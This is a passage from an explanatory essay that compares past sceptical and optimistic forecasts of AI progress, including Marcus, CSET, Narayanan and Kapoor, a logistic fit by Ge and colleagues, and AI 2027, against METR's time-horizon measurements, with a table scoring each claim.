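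METR's November tests suggest that AI models are particularly weak at judgement. Models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the tests they designed useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Progress can also vary widely between fields. METR (2026) reports that horizons for using a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software, and that Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon for making coffee in the real world was about two minutes. AI could therefore plateau at work that requires judgement or physical skill while its software horizon kept doubling. Showing a plateau in judgement would take several results on hard judgement tasks over time, not just one.

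### Forecasts of a wall

Sceptics have announced limits to AI progress many times. In March 2022, Gary Marcus argued in a *Nautilus* article, "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall", that larger models were starting to falter at truthfulness, reasoning and common sense. He wanted to combine neural networks with programs that manipulate symbols. The same year, CSET predicted that growth in training compute would soon slow because of cost, limited chips and the difficulty of coordinating so many processors. In 2024, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that developers were short of good text and had little commercial reason to build larger models.

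The table scores their main claims separately, because none of the forecasts was simply right or wrong.

| Claim | What followed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Marcus: larger models were already faltering at reasoning | GPT-4 was much better a year later, and reasoning models better still | Failed |
| Marcus: neural networks need to be combined with symbolic methods | Models now write and run programs, which may or may not count | Too vague |
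| CSET: growth in training compute would soon slow | Epoch estimates fivefold growth a year since 2020 | Failed, at least until 2025 |
| CSET: better algorithms and chips would matter more | Both improved quickly, alongside growth in compute | Held |
| Narayanan and Kapoor: training compute would keep growing for a while | Grok 4 used about 25 times as much as GPT-4 | Held |
| Narayanan and Kapoor: there might be a hundredfold increase in scale left, or none | Almost any result would fit | Too vague |
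| Narayanan and Kapoor: scaling alone has virtually no chance of producing AGI | Developers added reinforcement learning and reasoning | Untested |

CSET's forecast was sensible, but its timing was wrong. Its figures imply that the compute used by the largest models grew by a factor of about 5.3 a year from 2012 to 2020, almost the same as Epoch's estimate for the years since. The obstacles it listed were real, and companies overcame them by spending far more than most people expected. CSET never said that AI progress would stop.

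Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that progress sometimes stops suddenly, with no sign of it in the earlier trend. Processor clock speeds, for example, levelled off in the 2000s when manufacturers decided that faster processors cost too much for the benefit. The logistic calculation assumes a gradual slowdown, so it would not predict a sudden stop caused by a decision like that.

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) made a more precise forecast in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*. They fitted a logistic S-curve to METR's horizons for 15 leading models and found that its midpoint had already passed, on 6 June 2025. METR estimated horizons of roughly 100 minutes for the best models around that date. Since a logistic curve reaches half its limit at the midpoint, the fit implied a ceiling of a little over three hours.

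The S-curve fitted the data much better than METR's exponential, with an average squared error of 27 against 340. But Ge and colleagues measured these errors in minutes, which gives almost all the weight to the newest models. A 15-minute error on GPT-5 counts as 225 once squared, while a tenfold overestimate of GPT-2's horizon of a few seconds counts as almost nothing. METR fitted the logarithm of the horizon, so a given percentage error counts equally at any length.

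A new model soon exceeded the implied ceiling. Ge and colleagues' paper is dated 4 February 2026, and METR added Claude Opus 4.6 sixteen days later. Its horizon was about 12 hours after the March correction. Without the public tasks, the estimate is 7 hours 11 minutes, which is still about twice the implied ceiling.

Ge and colleagues had also proposed a second model, in which capability is the product of two S-curves, one for the base model and one for reasoning. The reasoning curve reached its midpoint in June 2026, and the model predicted that progress would level off without another breakthrough. METR's November results don't fit a levelling off, but a supporter of the model could say that a breakthrough had happened. Ge and colleagues said they wanted to show how fragile exponential forecasts were, not to make a rigorous forecast of their own. They were right about the fragility, since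 METR's original seven-month doubling time also proved too long for 2026.

Alexander ranks their paper first in a list of premature S-curves in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*. Repeated forecasts that the growth of solar power would level off come second, and United Nations projections that falling birth rates were about to stabilise come third.

He recommends Lindy's Law to people who don't claim to understand what drives AI progress. If the current trend began in 2019, it has lasted seven years, and its chance of ending within the next two is 2 ÷ (7 + 2), or 22%.

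One reply is that the answer depends on when the trend began. If it began with the faster growth that started in 2024, it has lasted about two and a half years, and the same formula gives a 44% chance of a change within the next two. That change could also be a further speed-up. Alexander's examples are selective too, since in all of them people predicted the end of a trend too early. Forecasters who expected airliners and processors to keep getting faster made the opposite mistake. His argument counts against confidence that progress is about to stop, but it gives little support for confidence that progress will continue.

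### Forecasts that were too high

Optimists have also made mistakes. *AI 2027*, a scenario that a group of forecasters published in 2025, included a chart of how long a software task AI would complete 80% of the time. According to Naam, the chart projected that by late 2026 AI would handle tasks that take people months. METR's latest result is about a work week, at a success rate of only 50%. Naam calculates that the chart is more than 100 times too high for real research tasks, although its creators had warned that performance on real work might lag well behind test results.

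The same scenario may have underestimated how much AI would speed up AI research. Zvi reads METR's estimate of roughly a twofold speed-up at Anthropic as several months ahead of the *AI 2027* timeline. If both readings are right, AI can make researchers much more productive while still failing at most long tasks on its own.

Some optimistic forecasts are as hard to score as the sceptical ones. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* forecasts that by the end of 2026, AI will have a 50% horizon of years to decades on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas, and a 90% horizon of hours or days. METR's estimate of a work week doesn't refute this, because METR's tasks are more varied. Testing the forecast properly would require a good estimate of how long people take on projects that last for years, and METR has already found it hard to time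 people on tasks that last a day.
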